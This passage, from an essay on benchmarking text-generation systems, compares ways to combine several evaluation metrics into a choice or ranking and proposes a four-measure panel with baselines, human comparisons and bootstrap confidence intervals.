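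An evaluator can instead set a minimum for each metric, drop the systems that fall short, and rank the rest by the metric that matters most. Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues chose GEM's datasets similarly, using strict criteria to exclude some of the 35 proposals before weighing the merits of the others. The minimums have to be fixed values, because a minimum such as the entrants' average would make each system's result depend on the other systems again. Too many minimums can also exclude good systems by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 77% chance of passing them all.

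Weights that the evaluator fixes in advance, on scales that don't depend on which systems are compared, give a complete ranking. If both metrics run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.60, whatever C scores. A scores higher than B only if recall has more than two-thirds of the weight. Readers can see this value judgment and recalculate if they disagree. But a good score on one metric can make up for a very bad one on another. A random-word system with no recall and perfect diversity would score 0.50, only slightly less than A.

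| Rule | A and B only | C at (0.1, 0.6) | C at (0.55, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale across systems and average | Tie | B | A |
| Dominance | A and B unranked | A and B unranked | A and B unranked |
| Diversity of at least 0.4, then highest recall | A | A | A |
| Equal weights on fixed scales | B | B | B |

The last two rules give different results for A and B because they reflect different priorities, which is a legitimate reason for them to differ. For most uses, setting minimums and then ranking the systems that meet them seems best, because users can usually say more easily what would make a system unacceptable than how much diversity a point of recall is worth.

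When people can't agree on which metrics matter most, a shortlist of models may be enough. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats each of the others on a majority of metrics. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from the OpenML machine-learning collection, majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 40. Another 21 had a clear winner, and the method narrowed the list of models for 18 of the remaining 19. Each metric still gets one vote, so four versions of accuracy could outvote the other metrics.

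### Three objections

People who choose a system often want one number, and averaging the metrics is the usual way to get it. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this an unspoken utilitarian principle. Liang and colleagues accept that single numbers are useful, and compare them to GDP and calorie counts. But a buyer only has to choose one system, and can do that without an overall score, either by finding one that no other system beats on any metric or by setting a minimum for each metric. Comparing hundreds of versions of a model automatically does require a single number. Anyone who does this should publish the weights and run the full panel on the final candidates, because the search may have exploited a flaw in the score.

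Reporting many metrics also makes it easier to select flattering results. If a new system is no better than the old one on any of ten independent metrics, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one test shows a significant improvement is 40%. *GEMv2* (2022) leaves developers in control of their evaluations and lets them choose from a wider range of metrics, which is convenient but allows this kind of selection.

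Using a single metric doesn't prevent selection either, because researchers can still choose its settings. Gehrmann and colleagues found that 69% of papers introducing summarisation models at major conferences in 2021 used only ROUGE, which has at least 192 configurations. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the metrics, their settings and the main comparison before seeing results, and then reporting everything. A claim that a model is better on at least one of ten metrics also needs a correction for multiple tests, but a claim that it is better on all ten doesn't. If the second claim is false, there is at least one metric on which the model is not better, and the test for that metric has at most a 5% chance of a false positive when each test uses a 5% threshold.

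The expense of a panel depends mostly on which measures the evaluator adds. HELM took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours on graphics processors, largely because it tested 30 models on 42 tasks. Once a system has produced its outputs, computing another word-based score on them takes almost no extra computing or money. Careful human evaluation is much more expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a protocol for finding factual errors that cost about $30 and took 20 to 30 minutes for each 300-word text. At that price, checking 100 texts from each of 20 systems would cost $60,000, while checking the same number from only the three best candidates would cost $9,000.

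### A panel for conditional text generation

For a system that answers questions or summarises documents, a reasonable panel has one measure for each of four questions.

| Question | Measure | Control baseline | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each output convey what it should? | Fact recall | Best constant output; outputs shuffled among inputs | A second person's answers to the same inputs |
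| Does it add anything false? | Fact precision against the source or other evidence | Outputs shuffled among inputs | The same second answers |
| Are the outputs varied enough? | Self-BLEU across inputs | Constant output; random words | The same number of human texts, of similar length |
| Does the collection resemble human writing? | Fréchet distance, with an encoder that played no part in training | Constant output; random words | A second sample of human texts of the same size |

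Fact recall and fact precision depend on a language model or a person as judge, self-BLEU on matching words, and the Fréchet distance on an encoder, so a fault in one of these is unlikely to affect the whole panel. A fault in the judge could still affect both fact recall and fact precision, so an evaluator should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Self-BLEU should be close to its value for human text, unless the system is meant to suggest ideas, in which case a count of workable ideas should replace self-BLEU.

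The baselines and human scores give the numbers a scale. Suppose the best constant output has a fact recall of 0.10, and a second person's answers have only 0.60 because people choose different facts to mention. A system with a recall of 0.50, which might look like a failure without the human comparison, has covered 80% of the distance between those two scores.

The evaluator should also report how much each score could vary by chance. For fact recall, a simple method is to draw a new set of inputs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two systems, using the same inputs for both. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give an interval. With 500 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each system, the interval would extend about 0.037 either side of the difference if the systems had separate inputs. If they share inputs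 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.017, which is narrow enough to detect a difference of 0.02.

Resampling the outputs with replacement doesn't work for self-BLEU, because a text drawn twice looks like repetition by the system. It can distort the Fréchet distance too. For both scores, the evaluator can split the outputs into batches of equal size, score each batch, and report how much the scores vary.

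Gordienko and colleagues resampled the test questions behind their rankings in this way. The top model stayed first in 87% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. Choosing one system is therefore somewhat safer than publishing a full ranking.

To choose a system, the evaluator first rejects any whose fact recall doesn't clearly exceed both baselines. The evaluator then sets a minimum precision, based on how much harm a false statement could do, and limits on how far self-BLEU and the Fréchet distance may differ from their values for human text. Finally, the evaluator uses fact recall to rank the remaining systems.

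The first step alone would reject all the broken systems from the four-sentence example, including the one that swaps nouns and has perfect content recall. A system that copied suitable passages from its training data could still pass, so anyone who also claims that the outputs are original needs a fifth measure.
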